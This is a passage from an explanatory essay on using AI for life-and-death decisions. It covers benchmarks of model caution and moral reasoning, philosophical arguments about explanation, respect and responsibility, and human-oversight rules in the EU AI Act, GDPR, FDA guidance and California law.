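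Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. The models should have refused half of these, which lacked information or contained a contradiction. Each question had its own penalty for a wrong answer. Other language models set the penalties by comparing questions four at a time, and their ranking of a sample agreed fairly well with that of 25 people (a correlation of 0.71).

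| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved many more problems than GPT-5 but more often answered questions that had no answer, so it did slightly worse overall. Letting models reason at length before answering had a similar effect. MiMo V2.5's score on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but the share of unanswerable questions it refused fell from 82% to 58%.

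The score rewards caution in general, though, so a model that refuses often will do well even if it does not identify which questions are dangerous. In a more revealing test, the researchers told four models to weigh the risk of each question before answering, and compared this with a simple hint about refusing. The hint improved every model's score. The instruction to weigh risk worked better than the hint for one model but worse for the other three, and it barely helped two of those. So prompting can make these models more cautious, but they are not good at identifying on their own where caution is needed.

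Some models respond to the size of the stakes when they gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain sum and a fifty-fifty bet, with average winnings from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average winnings to avoid the smallest bet and about 15% to avoid the largest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 0% to about 8%, and for two smaller open models it hardly changed. In a version where the bet was worth 10 tokens on average, Opus 5 was more cautious on behalf of a person than on its own behalf. It would accept 8.0 tokens for certain in place of the person's bet and 9.1 in place of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices whoever the bet was for.

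These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because the bets state the probabilities, while an exam question leaves a model to use its own uncertainty. A model that becomes more cautious with large sums may be copying people, who do the same, so its caution doesn't show that it grasps why $10 million matters. Mikaelson and colleagues found a more telling pattern in realistic scenarios. When the text said that a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, the models that avoided the risk kept doing so however the researchers reworded the case. But when a bad result was just a lower number and the models had to decide how much it mattered, small changes in wording shifted their choices. This is evidence for the performance version of the argument, because in unusual cases nobody will have written down what is at stake.

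*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep the same relative position, bold or cautious, across very different tasks. That would help a hospital choose between them, but a consistently cautious model may not be cautious in the right places. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) illustrates this by directly changing a model's internal activity. When the researchers strengthened a pattern linked to high stakes, the model urged someone buying a laptop to consider their long-term financial goals. When they weakened it, the model became more directive about serious decisions. Supporters of the constitutive version may feel that something so easily adjusted can't be concern for anybody. But alcohol also makes people less cautious, and this doesn't show that they never cared.

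### Who gets the kidney?

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer, so a system can't simply score well on them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney. People had chosen between the same pairs in earlier studies.

The models mostly made the same choice as people when one patient was younger or drank less and the two were otherwise alike, but differed from people when one factor had to be weighed against another. In one experiment, 289 people and several models compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People tended to put age first, but might still choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger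 patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In other cases where people disagree, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

Answers also varied far more between people than between one model's repeated answers. Across 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the models. This comparison is a little unfair, since one person asked repeatedly might be consistent too. The difference still matters for policy, because if every hospital used the same model, the same kind of patient would lose everywhere. The researchers also let both people and models choose to flip a coin. People did so in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the option was worded "I need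 more information".

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about similar choices. Ten of them treated a patient's features in ways that a simple sum of points can't capture, such as ignoring a factor until it passed a threshold. Six were unsure of their answers, and four changed their minds as they talked. Changing one's mind about which facts matter is close to what Smith meant by judgment, and a model asked for a single choice has no chance to do it.

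These results don't show that the models were wrong. Most people might be mistaken about how much age should count, and they may sometimes hesitate because they are reluctant to take responsibility. The results are relevant to the performance version of the argument only if human choices are the standard, and they are hardly relevant to the constitutive version.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of new human choices to 77%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. A decision tree, which is a branching list of yes-or-no questions, predicted 78% of the choices. If a decision tree can match people's choices as well as a language model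 does, matching them is poor evidence of understanding.

Some people want AI to do more than match human choices. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 150 Americans about three kinds of AI, all described as equally accurate. In 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation and military targeting, most people preferred the one that reasons like a thoughtful person. This does not clearly favour the constitutive version, because the description did not say that this AI would care about anyone. People may also have expected it to fail less often in unusual cases, which is the performance version.

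### Right answers for the right reasons

In 2026, Haas and colleagues published a roadmap for testing whether a language model has moral competence or only gives acceptable answers. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they borrow the distinction from linguistics, where competence is what a speaker knows and performance is what she says on a given occasion. They describe three difficulties. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the question. The second is that moral questions involve many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. The third is that a single model may answer from several incompatible moral points of view.

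The facsimile problem is the most important of these for life-and-death decisions. A model that has read thousands of discussions of organ allocation can repeat the usual conclusion in the usual words, and then fail when a case differs in a way that changes the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) supports this worry. It found that 13 models, large and small, overwhelmingly answered moral dilemmas in the language of universal principles and social contracts, which psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg place at the highest stages of moral development, stages that few people reach. Some of the models gave reasons that did not fit the action they chose. The elevated language is therefore weak evidence of how a model would act, and the same caution applies to the chatbot that described the woman's fear so well.

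Better tests examine how a model reaches its answer. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that existing tests mostly check whether a model shares human values, and pay too little attention to whether it spots the relevant features of a case. Kilov and colleagues examined this in 2025. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they scored how well models identified, weighed and combined those features, using ethicists as the baseline. Models did well on standard examples, but several did worse than untrained people when the researchers mixed the relevant details with irrelevant ones. A remark about a sister in a nurse's note is this kind of detail.

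*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that imitated reasoning should break down when someone attacks a particular inference. If a model gives a kidney to the younger of two patients because she would gain more years of life, one could ask whether it would still choose her if her other illnesses meant she would gain fewer years than the older patient. People should face the same test, since London argued that the reasons doctors give may not be the ones they acted on.

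All these tests bear on the performance version, because they check for weaknesses that would cause mistakes in new cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that moral competence in the strong sense also requires concern for others. If so, current models lack it, and passing the tests would not change that. A supporter of the constitutive version would have to explain who is worse off when a machine that passes all the tests decides correctly but doesn't care, and the most plausible answer is the person it decides about.

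## What is owed to the person whose life is at stake

Suppose a woman needs heart surgery and there are two plans for the operation, one from a machine and one from her surgeon. In careful trials, 5% of similar patients died under the machine's plans, but nobody can explain why those plans work. The surgeon can explain every step of his plan, but 8% of similar patients die under plans like his. Among 1,000 such patients, 30 more would die under the surgeons' plans than under the machine's. Anyone who still prefers the surgeon's plan must think it gives the patient something the machine's plan does not, and that this is worth adding three percentage points to her risk of death. That something might be reasons for the decision, respect, or a person who answers for the result.

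### Reasons

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. and never tell him what he is accused of. A year later, two men kill him. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that K. lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, plan around their rules, and challenge their mistakes. She thinks opaque algorithms can put real people in a similar position. Washington, D.C., scored its teachers with a complex, secret model and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain the results, and one of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people that way.

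Patients also need to know why a decision was made and what would change it. A man who must stop drinking to qualify for a liver transplant needs to know that while he still has time to do it. A woman who needs a new heart valve might prefer the risk of a second operation to taking blood thinners for life, which a mechanical valve would require. Her surgeon can tell her why he chose that valve and what she would give up with another kind. If the same valve were part of a plan from an AI with a low death rate, but nobody could explain the plan, nobody could tell her whether the low death rate depended on that valve. According to Buijsman, Chan argued in 2023 that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy.

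Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is more concerned with the public than with the patient. When governments or companies use AI to govern people, he argues, good results are not enough. Even if a dictator is wise and kind, he writes, his subjects have good reason to overthrow him. Those who govern must also follow fair procedures and have the right to govern, which comes from democratic authorisation. Citizens can't authorise or correct what they can't see, so those in power must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

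This argument gives the heart patient only limited grounds for complaint. Lazar thinks a person often has no valid complaint about a decision that was right on its merits, even if whoever made it lacked the authority to. The complaint belongs mainly to everyone else, because their shared right to decide who holds power has been ignored. He also discusses a treatment that works better than its rival although nobody knows why. He argues that such opacity is easier to accept in medicine because researchers can check the results in trials, and patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A defendant whom a program labels as likely to offend again often has none of these protections.

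A hospital could also publish what the system aims to do, which data it uses, how often it fails and for whom, and how to complain, all without explaining any single plan. Buijsman thinks this information would let people protest against a system that doesn't serve their interests. Vredenburgh similarly asks for the general rules behind decisions and the reasons for those rules, with free expert help for people who need to use them. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian government program that looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, so it demanded money from seasonal workers who owed nothing. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct their own cases without knowing how the program had processed each one.

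Robodebt used a simple rule, which anyone could check against their payslips. The heart patient can't check her plan this way. She may know that 95% of patients survive, and even that the system does well with women of her age, but not whether her plan properly accounts for an old chest injury. Buijsman accepts that information about the whole system leaves individual decisions hard to challenge. Her surgeon could get part of the answer by removing the injury from her record and running the program again. If the plan stayed the same, he would know that the injury had made no difference, but he still wouldn't know whether it should have.

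Some philosophers think explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to one is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, would give people a right to a justification instead. They imagine Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom needs to hear why the order is morally acceptable, given how ill each patient is and how likely each transplant is to succeed. Knowing how the algorithm works would not be enough, because a transparent algorithm could still mark patients down for driving a red sports car, and understanding this would make people trust it less.

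That is right about the queue as a whole, but Tom may accept its principles and still suspect that the algorithm has mixed up his blood tests with somebody else's. To find out, he needs to know which facts about him it used. That requires much less than a full explanation of the algorithm, and a hospital can usually tell him.

### Respect

Some critics think a machine can wrong a person just by deciding his fate, especially if it decides to kill him. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing someone is acceptable only if a human has considered whether it is justified, much as a judge must consider a defendant's case before sentencing him. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, argued that machines should not hold the power of life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. He thought a person should make the decision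 to kill and bear the moral burden of it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested in 2016 that letting a robot choose whom to kill fails to acknowledge the enemy's humanity, though he thought the case for such weapons was stronger than critics usually admit.

Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, find a similar objection to programs that help sentence criminals or choose whom to hire. They argue that conscience makes people spend longer on decisions with moral weight, and that handing these decisions to a machine that feels nothing "seems like cheating". They consider it dehumanising when a machine tells a person what he is worth, and when the people running it feel excused from guilt. But they mainly want to explain why people get angry about such systems, and anger doesn't establish that anyone has been wronged.

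Older weapons make the objection hard to state precisely. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody considers whether that person should die. Most countries have banned mines designed to kill people, but largely because of their results, since they go on maiming civilians long after a war. Artillery is a harder case for the critics, because a crew that shells a trench several miles away knows nothing about the individual soldiers in it, yet few people think artillery is disrespectful in itself. If respect requires someone to consider each victim, it rules out much of modern warfare. If it only requires a person to decide to attack the trench, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon there has arguably met the requirement. However, the weapon may select its victims after he has launched it, when he can no longer consider them.

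Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine's choices would be morally deficient even if they matched those of a good soldier, because a machine can't act for the right reasons. They compared the machine with a soldier who obeys the laws of war but kills out of racial hatred. Many people would object to sending him, even if he killed the same enemies as a decent soldier.

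Their argument concerns motivating reasons, the reasons that move someone to act. Babic and colleagues argue that normative reasons, which justify the act, are what matter when we assess an AI system. They point out that an appeal judge reviews the reasons given in a judgment and doesn't try to discover what moved the trial judge. They allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe. But a bribe, like racial hatred, is a bad motive, and we worry partly about what someone with such a motive will do next. A machine has no motive, so a fairer comparison is with a soldier who has gone numb after months of fighting. He may need help, but it isn't clear that his army wrongs the enemy by keeping him at his post.

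The objection is even weaker in surgery. A surgeon who adopts the machine's plan because he wants his patient to live is acting for the right reason, and he can still talk to her about her fears.

### Responsibility

When a machine causes a death, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it, but if it learns and changes in use, neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control what it does. Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, the commander couldn't have known that it would, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it,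 so he concluded it would be unethical to use such weapons.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replied in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. They argued that some harms are nobody's fault, and that the blame for the rest belongs to the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let people use a machine that was too dangerous. In their view, we should worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine falls short of the control needed to keep its risks acceptable. Peter Königs (2022) asked critics to say more clearly when responsibility gaps arise and why they would be so bad if they did.

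The surgical plans support the sceptics up to a point. If the woman dies although everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame under either plan, since both carry a known risk. But her family will also want to know what happened. An inquiry into the surgeon's plan can compare his reasoning with what he found during the operation, while an inquiry into the machine's plan may establish only that she was one of the 5%. Buijsman similarly argues that even if someone is always responsible, opacity can make it much harder to give an account of a mistake afterwards.

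In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that the word "autonomous" makes this worse. Engineers use it for a system that works without instructions at every step, but for Kant it meant the capacity to give oneself moral law, which no current AI system has. If a company attributes a failure to its system's autonomous behaviour, people may stop asking who set the system's goals, gave it permission to act and approved its use. Medsker and Virmani admit that there may be no single person who controlled everything that led to the failure. That can make it hard to find the right person to blame, but a court could still make the company pay. They also note that the European Union has withdrawn a proposed law on liability for AI.

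Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but she hadn't designed the software or disabled the emergency braking.

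The surgeon could end up in the same position if his hospital makes him sign a plan that he can't explain and has no real power to change. The family could then sue him, but his signature wouldn't protect the patient. This is a reason to hold the hospital and the developer liable for the parts they control, but it doesn't justify using the plan with the higher death rate.

### Who accepts the risk?

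If the patient is conscious and has time to think, she can choose the surgeon's plan and accept the extra risk. She may distrust what she can't understand, or suspect that the 5% average doesn't apply to her. She doesn't have to justify her reasons to anyone, because her body and her life are at risk. She can also choose the machine's plan without an explanation, just as people often agree to treatments that are poorly understood. But her doctors must tell her that there is no explanation, because consent requires honesty about what nobody knows.

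But a hospital chooses for everyone. If it allows only explained plans, 80 of every 1,000 patients will die, including many who would have given up an explanation for a better chance of living. If it offers both plans and a tenth of the patients choose the surgeon's, about 8 of those 100 will die, and about 45 of the other 900, for a total of 53. That is three more than if everyone had the machine's plan, but the extra deaths are among people who accepted the added risk. For an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows, the safer plan seems the better guess at what she would want.

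A pedestrian doesn't get to choose who drives the cars around her. No driver, human or computer, could explain a decision to her in the half second before a collision, so explanations matter to her mainly when the city decides whether to allow driverless cars, and after a crash. If the cars lower her own risk, it is hard to see what she gains from a ban. But suppose human drivers in her town kill eight people a year, six in cars and two on foot, while driverless cars would kill one person in a car and four on foot. Total deaths would fall from eight to five, but her risk would double so that passengers could be safer. She could reasonably object to that, especially if nobody had consulted her. Waymo's record suggests the opposite pattern, since injury crashes with pedestrians are among those its cars have reduced most.

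The percentages must mean something different in war, because a strike is supposed to kill its target. Suppose 5% of a machine's strikes kill a civilian by mistake, compared with 8% when soldiers choose the targets. Civilians nearby have good reason to prefer the machine, but an enemy soldier does not, since a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill him. The surgical patient gets a better chance of living in return for the missing explanation, while the soldier gets nothing for whatever respect he loses. He might also want a human opponent who could see that he was trying to surrender.

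### How many deaths could the objections justify?

The critics rarely say how many lives they would give up. Vredenburgh requires only that a right to explanation come at a "tolerable cost", meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject. By that test, a patient whose risk of death rises by three percentage points because her hospital insists on plans that come with an explanation seems to have a strong case for rejecting the rule. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can outweigh his objections if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, though some moral wrong would remain. He doesn't say how many lives would have to be saved. *Lecture I* (2024), his lecture on governing by algorithm, adds that cost-benefit analysis alone can't justify governing power.

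So the demand for reasons can justify any extra risk that patients choose for themselves, but it probably can't justify any of the 30 deaths if the hospital imposes the surgeon's plan on everyone. It may justify more where a program is used to exercise power over people and trials can't show that the program works, but then the number of lives at stake is also uncertain.

Heyns came closest to saying how respect should be weighed against lives saved. He wrote that if it is wrong in principle to let machines decide to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using them. This implies accepting any number of additional deaths, including those of civilians, rather than letting machines decide. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make the more modest claim that a machine's decision is deficient in at least one way, but they don't say how many lives that deficiency outweighs.

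Respect for a person's wishes can justify letting others die. Hospitals in many countries do not take organs from a dead man who refused to donate them, even if several patients die as a result. But he made his wishes known, and they concerned his own body. In the military example, the critics would have to tell civilians that one of them should be killed in three more of every hundred strikes so that a human chooses which enemy soldiers die. That is very hard to defend if the figures are reliable. If they aren't, the uncertainty is a strong reason not to use the weapon.

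A responsibility gap would not justify any of the 30 deaths if a hospital could follow the machine's plan and still compensate families, investigate deaths and hold people to account for careless choices. Responsibility might save lives over time if people learn from their mistakes. Suppose that inquiries cut deaths under surgeons' plans by 10% a year while the machine's death rate stayed at 5%. With 1,000 patients a year, the surgeons' plans would become safer in the sixth year, but they would have caused more deaths in total until the eleventh. The machine would probably improve in the meantime, particularly if the hospital investigated its failures as thoroughly. To do so, the hospital needs somebody with the time and information to notice that something is wrong, and the authority to stop using the machine's plans.

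## What human oversight is for and what the rules require

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor, correct, stop or overrule a system. Most rules on using AI in serious decisions call for it. People want it for different purposes, and an arrangement that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

### Four purposes

Suppose a hospital has more patients who need intensive care than it has beds. Every hour, a program ranks them by how much each would benefit from one, and the senior doctor on duty has to confirm the ranking before staff move any patient.

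She may be there to catch errors, for example when the laboratory has swapped two patients' blood results and the program has put the wrong patient first. She may also be there to weigh things the program can't, such as a patient's remark that he never wants to be on a ventilator again. The hospital may want somebody to answer for the decision if a patient dies waiting. The daughter of a man who didn't get a bed may want to speak to a person who can listen to her and change the decision if she is right.

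A second program that compares each new blood result with the patient's earlier ones might catch a swapped blood test more often than the doctor would, but it can't answer to an inquiry or talk to the patient's daughter. A patient liaison officer can talk to her for an hour but can't give her father a bed. If the doctor has five minutes to confirm the places of 30 patients, she has ten seconds for each, which is too little time to notice a swapped blood test. Her signature still gives the family someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

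*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash. People without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. The paper concludes that overseers need knowledge and real influence if their job is to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but may need less of both if they are only there to improve performance. That distinction is hard to apply in intensive care, where a fall in performance can mean more deaths.

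### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The doctor is "in the loop" if no patient moves until she approves. She is "on the loop", like the driver of a level 3 car, if the program assigns the beds unless she steps in. A person "in command", perhaps the medical director, decides whether to use the program, for which patients, and when to withdraw it.

The doctor in the loop is the most likely to hear about the patient who doesn't want a ventilator. But she sees one ranking at a time, and if the program places people with asthma slightly too low, each ranking may look reasonable. Finding that fault requires comparing months of rankings with what happened to the patients, which is a job for the person in command. A hospital may need both roles. These terms describe only a person's place in the process, so a doctor who confirms every ranking without reading it is still in the loop.

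### When oversight is effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

She needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a right to object if her colleagues routinely ignore objections. An unattractive option, such as delaying every transfer for an hour to repeat the blood tests, still counts.

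The doctor also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of her situation. She should know what the program is doing, where it tends to go wrong and what will happen if she intervenes, though she doesn't have to know everything about it.

The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job in which so little happens that no normal person could keep paying attention.

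Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she must want to reduce the risk. If the hospital also judges the doctor by how quickly she fills beds, she has a reason not to check the program's rankings too closely. Making her accountable can also backfire, because she may let a doubtful ranking stand if she has to file a report whenever she overrules the program. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

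According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The doctor with ten seconds per patient lacks epistemic access, so on this account she is not morally responsible for missing the swapped blood test, even though she signed the ranking. A hospital therefore can't fairly make her answerable by giving her a check she can't perform.

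Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power and knowledge is "sufficient" for a given job, which is the weak point of their account. They regard this vagueness as useful because jobs differ. A hospital can use their conditions to see why a check is likely to fail, but not to show that the check works.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. The term in their title comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, but they extend it to other systems, such as self-driving cars. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

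The tracking condition requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to check this is to ask what would happen if the facts changed. Suppose a hospital wants each intensive care bed to go to whoever would gain most from it. If a patient with asthma is in more danger than another patient and would benefit more from intensive care, she should rank higher. A program that had learned the asthma rule might rank her lower. It would also fail a patient who refuses a ventilator, unless somebody had entered his refusal. But the doctor is part of the arrangement, so if she knows about the refusal and can act on it, the arrangement as a whole may still meet the condition.

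The tracing condition is that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the medical director bought the program based on a brochure, its engineers never learned how the hospital would use it, and the doctor has her ten seconds. All of them have signed something, but none meets the condition. If the director had studied the trials, knew which patients the program served badly and took responsibility for using it, the condition could hold even on nights when the program assigned beds by itself, just as someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

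By this standard an automatic defibrillator could be under meaningful human control while a ranking that a doctor confirms every hour is not. That seems right if the aim is to catch errors or keep someone answerable, but it doesn't help the daughter who wants to talk to somebody. It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. If the managers mainly want to empty beds quickly, a program could serve that aim perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition excludes this only if saving money is not a "relevant moral reason", and people may disagree about that as much as about who should get the bed.

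### Article 14 of the European AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's article on human oversight. Under its first paragraph, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

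The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column of the table follows Sterz and colleagues, who compared a near-final version of the Act with their own conditions.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
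| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power, self-control |

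The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not otherwise require anyone to approve each decision, so a hospital could comply by having a doctor monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

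The words "safe state" in clause (e) matter because some programs, such as one that runs a ventilator, can't simply switch off. The bed program is easy to stop as long as the doctors can still rank patients themselves. Sterz and colleagues note that clause (a) leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and that the list doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs. The swapped blood results are an input error, so the doctor could interpret the ranking correctly and still miss the error.

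Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable people to stay aware of the bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital deploying the system can give a doctor more than ten seconds per patient. Article 26(2) partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

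European hospitals don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to take effect in August 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety law. The National Law Review includes employment and law enforcement in the first group and medical devices in the second.

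### A right to a human decision

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (quoted in Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

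Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a hospital could avoid it by having the doctor click a button to confirm the ranking. Regulators have tried to prevent this. European guidance says that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the British data protection regulator says that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person has merely rubber-stamped it. Some guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But if the program is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect overseer will agree with it in the other 99%. A high rate of agreement could therefore mean either that the doctor is careless or that the program is good, and only her response to its mistakes can show which.

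Many laws modelled on the GDPR also let people ask for a human to review an automated decision afterwards. This comes closest to giving the daughter someone to address. Green objects that this approach leaves the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask. A review could help Tom, the patient low in the queue for a kidney, because he may wait for years, but it is little use to a man who needed intensive care last night. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they are not yet law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

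### When a doctor's check replaces the regulator's

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a program can determine whether the FDA regulates it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or give her recommendations. It must also enable her to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it, according to the text of the FDA's guidance in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

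The stroke program analyses images, so it is a device. The CITI Program, an American provider of research training, notes that software meant for patients is generally a device too.

In January 2026, the FDA slightly changed which clinical decision support software it regulates as a medical device. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside FDA regulation. The agency will no longer enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a change in the FDA's reasoning about software for time-critical decisions. The agency used to say that such software did more than support a clinician, but it is now concerned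 that the clinician may not have time to review the basis of the recommendation. This is a better reason, and it means that a program that ranks patients for intensive care every hour would probably count as a device.

The exemption is sensible if clinicians do review the basis for a recommendation. But Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the criterion concerns what the software is *intended* to enable. If a doctor never opens the page that explains a recommendation, the program still doesn't count as a device, so the patient may get neither the regulator's check nor the doctor's.

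California has a stricter rule for decisions about medical necessity. Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional to deny or modify a request for care on these grounds. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that AI may not deny, delay or modify care by itself. The law covers health plans and disability insurers, and Reed Smith (2024) notes that breaking it may lead to civil and criminal penalties.

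Supporters of the law mostly pointed to what an algorithm can't weigh. According to a statement published by the California Senate, an algorithm doesn't fully know or understand a patient's history and needs. An insurer's doctor may not know them either, if she has seen only the file. The restriction on denials also reflects a judgement that a wrongful denial is worse than a wrongful approval, since a denial can deprive a patient of treatment while an approval mainly costs the insurer money. But the clause specifies only who may refuse care, not how long she must spend on each refusal, so an insurer could comply by using a physician who has as little time as the doctor in the intensive care unit.

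### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green studied 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on the human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that they all assume people can check an algorithm's decisions, and that nearly all the research contradicts this. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

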